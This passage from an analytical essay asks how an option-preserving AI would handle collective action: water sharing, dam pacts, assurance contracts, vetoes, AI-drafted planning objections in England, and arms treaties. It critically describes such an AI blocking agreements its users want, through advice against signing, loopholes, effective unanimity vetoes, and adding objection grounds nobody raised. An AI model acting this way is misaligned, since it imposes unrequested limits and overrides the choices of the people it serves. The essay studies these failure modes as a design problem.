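The reply works for large, visible harms. Suppose ten farmers have 2 bits each, and Ben starts diverting Ana's water at night, which would raise him to 2.5 bits and leave her with 1. With ξ = 2, P would fall by 0.32 bits. At βᵣ = 5, the AI is about three times as likely to stop the diversion as to allow it. Stopping it also protects Ana that night, whereas a fine a month later would come too late to save her crop.

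Small harms spread over many people are harder for the AI to handle. In an association of fifty, suppose that Ben gains 0.1 bits by skipping his dues and each of the other 49 members loses 0.003. Together they lose 0.147 bits, so the AI should side with them. But P falls by only 0.002 bits, which makes the AI less than 1% more likely to act than not. If its model rounds to the nearest hundredth of a bit, each member's loss becomes zero and the AI will side with Ben. If all fifty members skip their dues, P falls more than forty times as far, but the AI may consider each case separately and never add them up.

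The choice of baseline can also hide free-riding. If the AI compares Ana's options with what she would have if Ben did not exist, Ben takes nothing from her by staying at home on digging day, as he would by diverting water. To prevent the free-riding, the AI would have to make him dig, which by its own measure would restrict someone who had harmed nobody.

A designer might have the AI stop large, visible takings and leave small ones to the group's own penalties, without shielding anyone from those penalties. Preventing every taking would be a poor way to protect freedom, because the AI would have to watch all fifty members, and a lock that prevents anyone from drawing extra water would restrict all of them every day. Under a fine, a member whose barn is on fire can still take the water and pay afterwards.

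## Binding promises

A group can fine a member who never agreed to the rule he broke. But people also accept penalties voluntarily. They sign contracts that make it expensive to break their word, because otherwise nobody would rely on their promises.

Textbooks list two legal privileges of a corporation, the right to sue and the right to be sued. As Schelling explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. A bank lends to a firm because it can take the firm to court. If nobody could sue the firm, it would have the extra option of keeping the money, but it would struggle to borrow any. Contract law gives individuals the same power to make promises. They can still break a contract, because courts usually make them pay for the loss they cause rather than force them to do what they promised.

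In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) considers people who restrict their own choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. They may fear a passion, a change in their preferences, or a tendency to choose differently when the moment comes. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. Elster stresses that these are exceptions and people usually prefer more options to fewer. An AI that assumes people want more options will usually be right, but it can easily miss the exceptions.

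### Ten villagers and a dam

Suppose ten villagers can build a dam if at least eight of them turn up to work. If each turns up with probability 0.7, independently of the others, they succeed 38% of the time. Anyone who turns up has a 54% chance of working without getting a dam. Now suppose they sign an enforceable pact, after which only illness and accidents keep people away and each turns up with probability 0.95. They then succeed 99% of the time.

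The pact takes away each villager's choice between working and staying at home, a loss of 1 bit. If the dam lets each household choose between two crops every season, the pact raises the expected value of that crop choice from 0.38 to 0.99 bits a season. By the second season, the total gain exceeds the loss.

The two probabilities are invented, and real villagers would not decide independently, but experiments support the direction of the effect. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes a study by Chen and Komorita in which players pledged money to a common fund. Players were much more willing to bind themselves if the others were bound too. Contributions reached up to 73% of what players had when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, compared with 36% when it bound only the person who made it.

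Contracts also help self-interested AI agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas. The models defected throughout when they played once with no way to commit. The most effective remedies were contracts, under which players paid each other based on their actions, and mediators, to which players could delegate their decisions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let agents negotiate the terms themselves in a board game where players often needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Enforceable contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

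### Before signing, after signing and on the day

An option-preserving AI could undermine the dam by advising people not to sign, and whether it does may depend on its list of goals. For example, it might use Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power with ζ = 2 and count only the day of the work. If the only goals are "dam" and "no dam", a villager without a pact can get the dam with probability 0.463 by working and no dam with probability 0.804 by staying at home. Her power is log₂(0.463² + 0.804²), or −0.22 bits. If the pact obliges her to work, her power rises to −0.02 bits, although she can no longer hinder the dam by staying at home. But if the list also distinguishes a day at work from a day off, the pact lowers her power from 0.25 bits to −0.02. An AI that used the longer list and considered only that day would tell all ten villagers not to sign.

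The AI might instead let its user sign but insist on a way out, such as a vague clause. Schelling observes that a visible loophole weakens a threat, and it weakens a promise for the same reason. If such loopholes lowered each villager's reliability from 0.95 to 0.8, the chance that a dam gets built would fall from 99% to 68%.

Evidence is mixed on whether letting people withdraw their contributions reduces cooperation. Kurzban and colleagues had groups of five contribute to a common account over ten rounds of 90 seconds. Contributions stayed fairly stable in groups where players could only raise them during a round, but declined over the rounds in groups where players could also lower them. With only five groups in each condition, the overall difference was not statistically significant. *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren, 2004) reports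 high contributions even though players could withdraw at any time. In that experiment the group got either the whole good or nothing, so a player whose withdrawal would have lost the good for everyone may have had little reason to withdraw.

People are most tempted to leave on the morning of the work, when the effort is immediate and the water is months away. *Revising Commitments*, by Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, reports a field experiment in rural Malawi in which people could revise earlier decisions about when to receive money. They shifted more of it towards the present if the first payment was close, or if an earlier survey had shown that they gave extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone who asks to leave may therefore be responding more to how close the work is than to any new information about the dam.

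Suppose Ben's assistant gets him out of the pact that morning. With nine villagers left, the chance of a dam falls from 99% to 93%. If a second villager leaves, it falls to 66%, and if a third leaves, the dam is impossible. Ben gains 1 bit for the day and loses 0.06 bits a season, so his assistant would advise him to stay only if it looked about 17 seasons ahead. The ten villagers together lose 0.6 bits a season, so their total loss exceeds his gain by the second season. As with exemptions from the fishing quota, the damage is much greater if other villagers have assistants that give the same advice.

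### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people join. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, collecting pledges only if a campaign reaches its target. In the village, each person could promise to work on the dam if enough others promise too. If too few do, no one is bound. An option-preserving AI has less reason to object to this conditional promise than to an unconditional one, because its user gives up an option only when the dam has a good chance of success.

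The threshold should be higher than the number of workers needed. If the contract takes effect with exactly eight signatures, all eight people must turn up, which happens only 66% of the time. With nine signatures, the chance that at least eight turn up is 93%. Requiring all ten would raise it to 99%, but any one villager could then block the dam by refusing to sign.

Assurance contracts have two weaknesses. A villager who expects too few signatures has little reason to add hers, and one who expects enough without hers would rather enjoy the dam for free. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested a possible remedy. Groups of ten students had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project that was worth 600 to the group on average, and always more than it cost. Students could not withdraw pledges, but if the group missed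 the target, they got their money back and, in some versions, a bonus of 20% of their pledge.

| What pledgers got if the campaign failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and a bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and a bonus on pledges from the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The bonus works because it makes pledging profitable for anyone who expects the group to fail, so a group can no longer fail just because everybody expects it to. The difference in success between the two bonuses may be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less. When the bonus applied to all pledges, many players waited until the last seconds and some groups narrowly missed the target. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) adds that offering a bonus can show contributors that a project is good.

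All the versions included refunds, so the experiment cannot show how much the refunds helped. But refunds alone were not enough, since more than half of these worthwhile projects failed without a bonus. Campaigns without a bonus usually failed if they started slowly. This is a problem for an option-preserving assistant, which would advise its user to wait and see who else signs because that keeps the user's options open longest. If every assistant gave that advice, nobody would sign first.

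### An AI that binds itself

Heitzig and Potham prove that their AI would make binding promises about its own behaviour. Suppose Ana wants a full barn, and the AI controls the water gate. Rice will fill the barn if the AI opens the gate in May, but not otherwise, while millet will fill it with probability 0.6 whatever the AI does. The AI would open the gate for rice anyway, but Ana thinks there is only an even chance of that, so she sows millet. If the AI commits to opening the gate, she sows rice and is certain of a full barn.

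The proof generalises this example. If the AI commits to exactly what it would have done without a commitment, Ana can act as before and do just as well, since the AI's behaviour has not changed. But she now knows what it will do, so she may find a better plan. Her ability to attain each goal therefore stays the same or rises, and so does the AI's score.

The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person and an AI that fully maximises its objective. It also assumes that none of her goals concern whether the AI has committed. In the 2025 version of their measure, Heitzig and Potham relied instead on people's caution about anything the AI has not ruled out. In practice, nobody could follow every detail of a complicated commitment. One solution they discuss is a set of labelled buttons that each commit the AI to a different way of behaving.

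The result does not extend directly to promises between people. The AI loses nothing because it commits to what it would have done anyway. Ben's promise to work on the dam is useful because he might otherwise stay at home, so he may lose something by making it. His promise also involves other people, whom the proof leaves out. Part of the reasoning still applies, since Ana can plan better if she knows what Ben will do. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, a promise that the AI expects Ben to keep can therefore raise Ana's power and lower his. Whether the village gains overall depends on numbers like those for the dam.

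Some commitments work by taking options away from someone else. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller has already bound himself to ask for $19,000, there is no sale, although both men wanted one.

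The buyer's bet works only if the seller cannot release him from it, whereas a promise is made to the person who benefits, and that person can waive it. A designer could use this difference as a rough test, making the AI more willing to support a commitment if the people it affects want it and can cancel it, as the villagers could by agreeing to abandon the dam.

### When people should be able to leave

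The strongest case for exits concerns promises that people make under pressure. Schelling gives the example of the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, and threatening him to change it is useless for the same reason. Courts refuse to enforce contracts signed at gunpoint partly because a promise that nobody can enforce is hardly worth extorting. This protection can also hurt victims. A kidnapper may be willing to free a hostage who promises not to identify him, but the hostage cannot make that promise binding. Even so, an AI that helps someone escape a coerced contract makes coercion less profitable and does little harm to honest agreements.

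Mistakes are easiest to correct before anyone relies on the promise. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often an AI should ask for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI acts on the first order, her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once and starts again when her answers differ, the figure is 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation brings no further improvement. An assistant could ask for confirmation in the same way before its user signs. Some laws also allow people to withdraw early. Buyers in the European Union can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. A villager who withdraws a month before the work begins gives the others time to replace him, which they would not have if he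 withdrew that morning.

Very long promises bind a person whose circumstances and values may have changed. California law, for example, prevents employers from enforcing a contract for personal services against a worker for more than seven years. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who begs them to let him go. The answer is fairly easy for Ulysses, because he predicted the request and told them to ignore it. The question is harder if Ben asks to leave the pact because his child is ill, since he may never have considered that possibility when he signed. The pact could list such reasons so that the villagers can allow for them when they decide how many signatures they need, but they can't allow for an unlisted exit that an AI finds later.

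People may also present a rule as self-restraint when it mainly restrains others. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster revises his earlier view that constitutions are chiefly a form of self-binding. He thinks it closer to the truth that people in politics try to bind others, and notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. An AI should therefore check that a person agreed to a pact before holding them to it. A pact that the villagers' parents signed binds them much less than one they signed themselves.

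People who hesitate to bind themselves for long can split the promise into small parts. In Schelling's example, two people will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross only if the other does. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment. Splitting the promise would work better for Ana and Ben's channel, where every cleared metre helps a little, than for a dam, which holds no water until it is finished.

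## Vetoes, objections and hold-outs

A pact that needs all ten villagers' signatures gives each of them a veto, the power to stop a group decision alone. An AI that refuses to let anybody lose options gives each member of a group the same power, although the group did not choose this. The AI blocks any proposal that would lower even one member's option count, so the group in effect decides by unanimity.

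The AI's rule can be stricter than unanimity. Under a unanimity rule, Ana can accept a new channel across her field in return for a bridge or some money. An AI that looks only at her options may still count the land she loses and block the channel after she has agreed. Letting her waive the protection would make the two rules much the same. Heitzig and Potham's formula is less strict than either, because gains to others can outweigh one person's loss, unless that person is in a small group and loses their last bit.

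### How vetoes add up

If each of *n* people objects to a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the proposal survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each person objects | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | practically 0 |

If any of 1,000 people can veto a proposal and each decides independently, the proposal has an even chance of passing only if each person objects to no more than about one proposal in 1,400.

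People accept many small losses because objecting takes an evening. An assistant that checks every proposal for any reduction in its user's options has no such reason to accept them. If assistants raised each member's objection rate from 1% to 3%, a group of 100 in which any member can block a proposal would pass about one in twenty instead of more than a third.

Independence means that one person's objection doesn't change the probability that another person will object, which is a strong assumption. Suppose each of a hundred members objects to 1% of proposals. If everyone objects to the same 1% because those proposals are so bad, the other 99% pass. But if every proposal harms exactly one member, like a pumping station that has to stand beside somebody's house, nothing ever passes. A designer therefore needs to know who objects to what, as well as how often people object.

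### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

*The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), considers which decision rule a person would choose before she knows what the group will decide. She faces two kinds of cost. External costs are those that other people's actions impose on her, including the actions of a majority that outvotes her. These fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to get that agreement, and they rise quickly as the required number grows. She should choose the rule with the lowest total cost.

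Buchanan and Tullock argue that a person choosing a voting rule would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. These decision costs are the only reason they find for accepting less than unanimity. In their example, smoke from a factory damages nearby houses. If the smoke does more damage than a filter costs, the householders can pay for the filter and everyone gains, so everyone can agree.

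We can quantify both the time spent redrafting and the harm of being overruled. Suppose 100 members each object independently to 3% of drafts, and the group writes a new draft whenever one fails. Each draft takes every member an evening, and being overruled is as bad for a member as losing 200 evenings.

| Objections a draft can survive | Drafting cost per member | Expected cost of being overruled | Total, in evenings |
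|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unanimity) | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 49 (majority) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The best of these rules lets a proposal pass despite up to two objections. Unanimity would be the best rule only if being overruled were worse for a member than losing about 2,100 evenings. Losing a footpath is not that bad, but losing a home might be, which is one reason to protect a few rights with a veto.

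Buchanan and Tullock's answer is to separate the choice of a rule from the decisions made under it. The members can agree unanimously on a rule under which two objections don't block a decision, because none of them knows who will be overruled and all expect to save time. Some decisions made under that rule will leave somebody worse off, but each member expected to gain from the whole series when she accepted the rule.

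This suggests that an option-preserving AI should protect members when the group adopts its rules, but should not apply the same test to every later decision. Applying it each time would restore the unanimity rule that the members had unanimously given up.

The argument is weaker for someone who can foresee her losses. If Ana's house stands beside the only possible site for the pumps, she knows she will be the one overruled and has good reason to reject the rule. The arithmetic in the first table also applies to agreeing on the rule itself, and Buchanan and Tullock claim only that such a rule may win everyone's consent. If it doesn't, the existing arrangement continues, which favors those who already benefit from it.

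### The Polish parliament

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, gave every deputy a veto. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit, and the chamber accepted that his objection alone could block the extension. The Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, so a single objection could cancel weeks of agreed business. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected a speaker.

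Between 1573 and 1763 the Sejm met about 150 times, and roughly a third of those sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Such failures became more common over time, and under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

Unanimity had been the custom long before 1652, but deputies had usually persuaded or pressed dissenters to give way. After that, a single deputy was more willing to hold out against everyone else. The veto also made the Sejm cheap to sabotage, since a foreign government or a rich nobleman had to bribe only one deputy. An assistant that vetoed proposals for its user would create a similar weakness if an outsider could deceive it or take control of it.

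The Poles could get round the veto by declaring a session a confederation, which decided by majority. One such session adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country. The veto was one cause of this, because it had blocked reforms of the army and taxes for decades.

### Holding out for a better price

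Someone with a veto may use it against a proposal that does her no harm, so that she can be paid to withdraw it. If ten landowners each demand 15% of the profit from a channel, their demands total 150% and nobody digs the channel.

The legal scholar Michael Heller described the result in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). In Moscow in the early 1990s, he saw shops standing empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different agencies and organisations held the rights to sell, lease or occupy a shop, or to collect its rent, and a trader needed all of them to agree. Heller called such a resource an anticommons. So many people can block its use that it goes to waste, which is the reverse of the problem with Hardin's pasture.

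*Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), by James Buchanan and Yong Yoon, shows mathematically that when several people can each block the use of a resource, even they can end up poorer. Suppose a hundred farmers would pay anything from 0 to 100 points for water from a channel, spread evenly over that range. A single owner of the channel earns most by charging 50, so 50 farmers buy water and the owner collects 2,500 points. If four people each own a stretch and set their own toll, each charges 20. The total price is then 80, so only 20 farmers buy, and the four owners together collect 1,600. With nine owners, the total price is 90, ten farmers buy and the owners together collect 900.

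How often this happens in practice is less certain. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that scattered patents could deter medical research. When John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biomedical researchers in 2005, hardly any had delayed or changed a project because of other people's patents, and none had abandoned one. Few regularly checked for patents. These results are reassuring about people, who can overlook a right that nobody enforces, but much less reassuring about software that would check every time.

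### AI-written planning objections in England

Anyone in England may comment on an application to build, and the council must consider every relevant point. No single objection can block an application. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, from the newsletter longwall, explains that a point carries the same weight whether one resident raises it or dozens do. But officers must read and record every comment, so objections that are easy to make raise the cost of deciding, in Buchanan and Tullock's terms, even when they don't change the decision.

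Objector, a service launched at the end of 2025, analyses a planning application and ranks the possible objections by their impact. For £45, it provides letters, reports, a video and speeches, according to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use*. Guildford Society's *Planning* adds that neighbours can crowdfund a £249 version to oppose larger schemes, and that many residents use ChatGPT instead.

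These tools help people who already want to object, so they are not option-preserving AIs. But a chatbot can also add new grounds to an objection. longwall describes a resident who accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a first draft, the resident asked whether there was anything to add, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage and community identity, none of which the resident had mentioned. An assistant that searched for every possible loss of options would be designed to add grounds like these.

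Defenders of the services argue that they open up a right that only well-advised people could use effectively. Developers have long hired planning consultants and lawyers, while a resident might have had to pay thousands of pounds for similar help. Hannah George, who co-founded Objector, says the service screens applications for free, tells people whether they have valid grounds, and reduces repetitive or purely emotional objections. If so, each objection might take an officer less time. Duck (2026), a property lawyer who warns developers about floods of objections, accepts in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* that AI has reduced the imbalance between residents and applicants.

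In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), the civic technology charity mySociety agrees that the old barriers rationed access, but describes planning as a contest in which one side's success is the other's failure. If both sides use AI to write more, both have higher costs and neither gains an advantage. Planning then has the same structure as the silted channel. mySociety is probably too pessimistic about objections that contain real information, since a developer who learns that a road floods every winter can design a better scheme.

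### Warnings and measurements

longwall fears that the planning system will grind to a halt. The evidence so far is much more modest, and a good deal of it consists of striking individual cases. One resident in the Midlands sent more than 500 emails about a single application, including a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one Manchester application, but gives no source for the figure. If an officer spent five minutes on each, they would take about 132 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Somebody noticed these cases because they were extreme, so they give little idea of what a typical application attracts.

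In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched more systematically, looking across 12 countries for surges in the number or complexity of requests to public services. They kept only those that officials or another credible source had linked to AI. They found 84, including one in UK consultations on local plans, the documents that set out where councils will allow building. The strain has been moderate so far. Their method cannot show that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and it probably misses others that nobody publicly blamed on AI.

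Evidence about delays is thinner. Geoff Keal runs the company that operates the Planning Portal, which handles roughly 95% of planning applications in England. The Guildford Society quotes him as saying that broader and better objections are slowing the system down, but he gives no figure. In November, *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays* (Eichler, 2026) reported a survey in which 69% of respondents named councils' lack of resources as the main cause of delay. AI may well be making that shortage worse, since an overstretched office has little time for a 160-page letter. But the backlog predates chatbots, and stopping AI-written objections would not clear it.

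### The government's response

In a written answer in November 2025, the government acknowledged concerns about AI-generated objections and promised to consider them, but gave no assessment of the objections' effects (Parallel Parliament, *Planning Permission*, 2025).

Public bodies have since tried to improve what people submit. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, which applies to appeals and examinations, tells people to declare any substantial use of AI and take responsibility for its accuracy. Anyone who uses AI improperly may have to pay other parties' costs. The Planning Advisory Service, which advises council planners, addresses the AI systems themselves in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. The guidelines, which work only if AI platforms follow them, recommend 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on an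 application and tell the systems not to invent case law or encourage automated mass submissions.

The housing ministry is also trying to speed up planning decisions. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a trial in which a tool called PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that took staff 18.5 hours. A separate prototype, which three councils began testing in May 2026, helps officers assess applications, though the officers still make the decisions. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) gives a target of cutting decisions on home extensions and similar work from eight weeks to four.

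Councils could cut objections faster by charging fees or limiting how many each person may send. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work against most surges, but the measures deter poorer and less confident people most, so they would remove much of the access that defenders of the AI services value. A limit on numbers also wouldn't prevent someone from sending a single 160-page letter. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a surge, for example by adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services, so that fees are not the only remedy.

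## Arms races and treaties without an enforcer

No higher authority can make states keep a treaty the way a council can enforce a planning decision or a water association can shut a member's gate. A state that restrains itself therefore has to consider what will happen if the others don't.

### The security dilemma

Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) made this observation about states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* and called the problem the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British rightly saw it as a threat to them. They often overlooked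 that their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

An arms race can start even if every government is content with what it has. Leaders change, and no government can bind its successors, so a peaceful neighbour may not stay peaceful. Governments can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommends building after comparing what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but it leaves out the possibility that neither would build.

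### Two states with 8 units each

Suppose North and South each hold 8 units of resources, and each unit gives a state one option. Arming uses up 4 of a state's units. A state that arms alone seizes 6 units from the other, but if both arm, neither can seize anything. Each cell lists North's units first and South's second, with the bits in brackets.

| | South stays unarmed | South arms |
|---|---|---|
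| **North stays unarmed** | 8, 8 (3 and 3 bits) | 2, 10 (1 and 3.3 bits) |
| **North arms** | 10, 2 (3.3 and 1 bits) | 4, 4 (2 and 2 bits) |

North ends up with 2 more bits if it arms, whatever South does, and the same is true of South. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both arm and have 2 bits each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had armed.

Suppose each government consults an option-preserving AI that guards its option to arm. Even without recommending arming, an AI that blocks every treaty that would remove this option will leave both governments armed and at 2 bits. The AI could defend its advice with its own count, because a state that disarmed alone would fall from 2 bits to 1. But the count leaves out Jervis's condition that each state would give up the power to defect if the others did too. An AI that considered both states disarming together would find that each gains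 1 bit.

### Limits and inspection

An arms-control treaty removes the same option from both sides, either entirely or above an agreed limit. No court can punish a breach, so the main deterrent is that the other side would stop restraining itself too. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that such reciprocity depends on each side being able to tell cooperation from defection, which is why treaties provide for inspection.

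Suppose inspectors may discover that North is arming early enough for South to arm too, leaving North with 4 units instead of 10. If the chance of timely discovery is *d*, cheating gives North an average of 10 − 6*d* units, compared with 8 for keeping the treaty, so cheating pays only if *d* is below one third. For a government that counted bits, the threshold would be lower, about one quarter, because the step from 8 units to 10 is small on a logarithmic scale. Imperfect inspection can therefore deter cheating if it gives South time to respond. Jervis adds that states can also disarm in small steps.

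New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Republic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. According to a compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it. The limits seem to have more or less held for several years without inspections, but the United States became less and less able to confirm this.

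In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response to the offer. The United States wants a new agreement that includes China. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that there are still no negotiations.

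The United States and Russia could each have left New START on three months' notice, but neither did. The treaty expired on its set end date, which freed both to arm again without either taking the blame for leaving.

### The case for keeping the option to arm

The best reason to protect a state's option to arm is that some mistakes are final. Suppose North joins a treaty and keeps it, and South keeps it with probability *p*. North then averages 2 + 6*p* units, compared with 4 if both had stayed armed. Joining is better if *p* is above one third, or above one half if North counts bits (the base-2 logarithm of its units).

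These odds assume that North survives betrayal with 2 units. If South could seize all but one unit, betrayal would leave North with 0 bits, and North would need to be more than two thirds sure of South. If South could take everything, an AI that averaged bits would refuse to disarm unless it was certain of South, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states that are easy to destroy have the most reason to arm heavily or even attack first. The threat of retaliation also doesn't protect a state that would be conquered, because it couldn't retaliate in the next round.

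Many governments now have the example of Ukraine in mind. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine had nobody to enforce it. It is less clear that keeping the weapons would have protected Ukraine, since Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine might not have been able to make the weapons usable.

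Inspection would not have helped, because Russia's army was never a secret. Inspection removes the reason to stay armed when the danger is a hidden build-up and a state that discovers it still has time to rearm. If South needs two years to rebuild its forces and North needs one, even an accurate report on the day North starts comes too late. And as Jervis says, no inspector can report what a future government will want. An adviser can also be too ready to assume that another state is arming out of fear. Jervis argues that British leaders who had learned from the First World War to think this way treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, with disastrous results.

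Some of the conflict disappears if the AI distinguishes between defending a country and attacking one. In the example, arming benefits a state only because it can seize 6 units by spending 4. If mountains on the border limited the seizure to 3, North would have 8 units unarmed and 7 armed against an unarmed neighbour, and 5 unarmed and 4 armed against an armed one, so neither state would arm. For a similar reason, some American analysts around 1960 thought that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. An AI could guard a state's ability to survive an attack more firmly than its ability to launch one, although many forces, like the British navy, serve both purposes.

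### The right to leave

A withdrawal clause preserves each state's option to leave the treaty and rearm. If North can do this before South's betrayal takes effect, its worst result is 4 units, the same as without a treaty. It then loses nothing by joining, however little it trusts South. But if the notice period is shorter than the time South needs to rearm, North can leave and briefly be the only armed state.

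The clause also weakens the treaty, because it lets a state leave in the situation the treaty was written for. The 1997 landmine ban prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026), but Russia's western neighbours gradually did. A member can normally leave six months after giving notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Poland followed on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five cited the increased military danger from Russia (Reuters, *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025). These are the most departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

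According to Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, the governments leaving the treaty want every tool available against possible Russian aggression. An option-preserving AI that counted only governments' options would probably agree with them. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that landmines, the one option these governments gained, may harm their own citizens more than they harm an enemy, since civilians made up 85% of recorded landmine casualties in 2023. If the AI also counted the options of farmers who may be unable to enter their fields for decades, it could reach the opposite conclusion.

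Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The ban was meant to prevent such casualties. The five withdrawals from it can't explain the figure, because the earliest took effect in the last week of the year.

A state that withdraws from the landmine ban is normally released after six months, but if it is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. This keeps states bound when they are most tempted to leave, which is the usual purpose of binding oneself. It probably also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave early, since a government that waited until it was invaded might have been unable to leave until the war ended. Ukraine, which was already at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, but none of them can make Ukraine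 comply.

### How many countries will stay

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked what treaties can achieve if no third party enforces them. In his model, any country can join or leave, and an agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

Barrett works through an example with ten identical countries in a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Every country benefits from all the pollution that the ten prevent together, but pays only for its own share of the work:

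Net benefit = 10 × total pollution prevented − 0.125 × (own pollution prevented)²

Members choose the amount that is best for all members together, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
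| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When every country is a member, any one of them can raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. Members continue to have an incentive to leave until only three remain. A fourth country would lose by joining them, because it gets 6,200 outside and would get 5,600 inside. The three-member agreement achieves only 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

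When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by preventing less pollution. This punishment is credible because it is in their own interest, but it is small. If the other nine carried on as before, a country that left would get 36,200. Their response reduces this by only 3,600.

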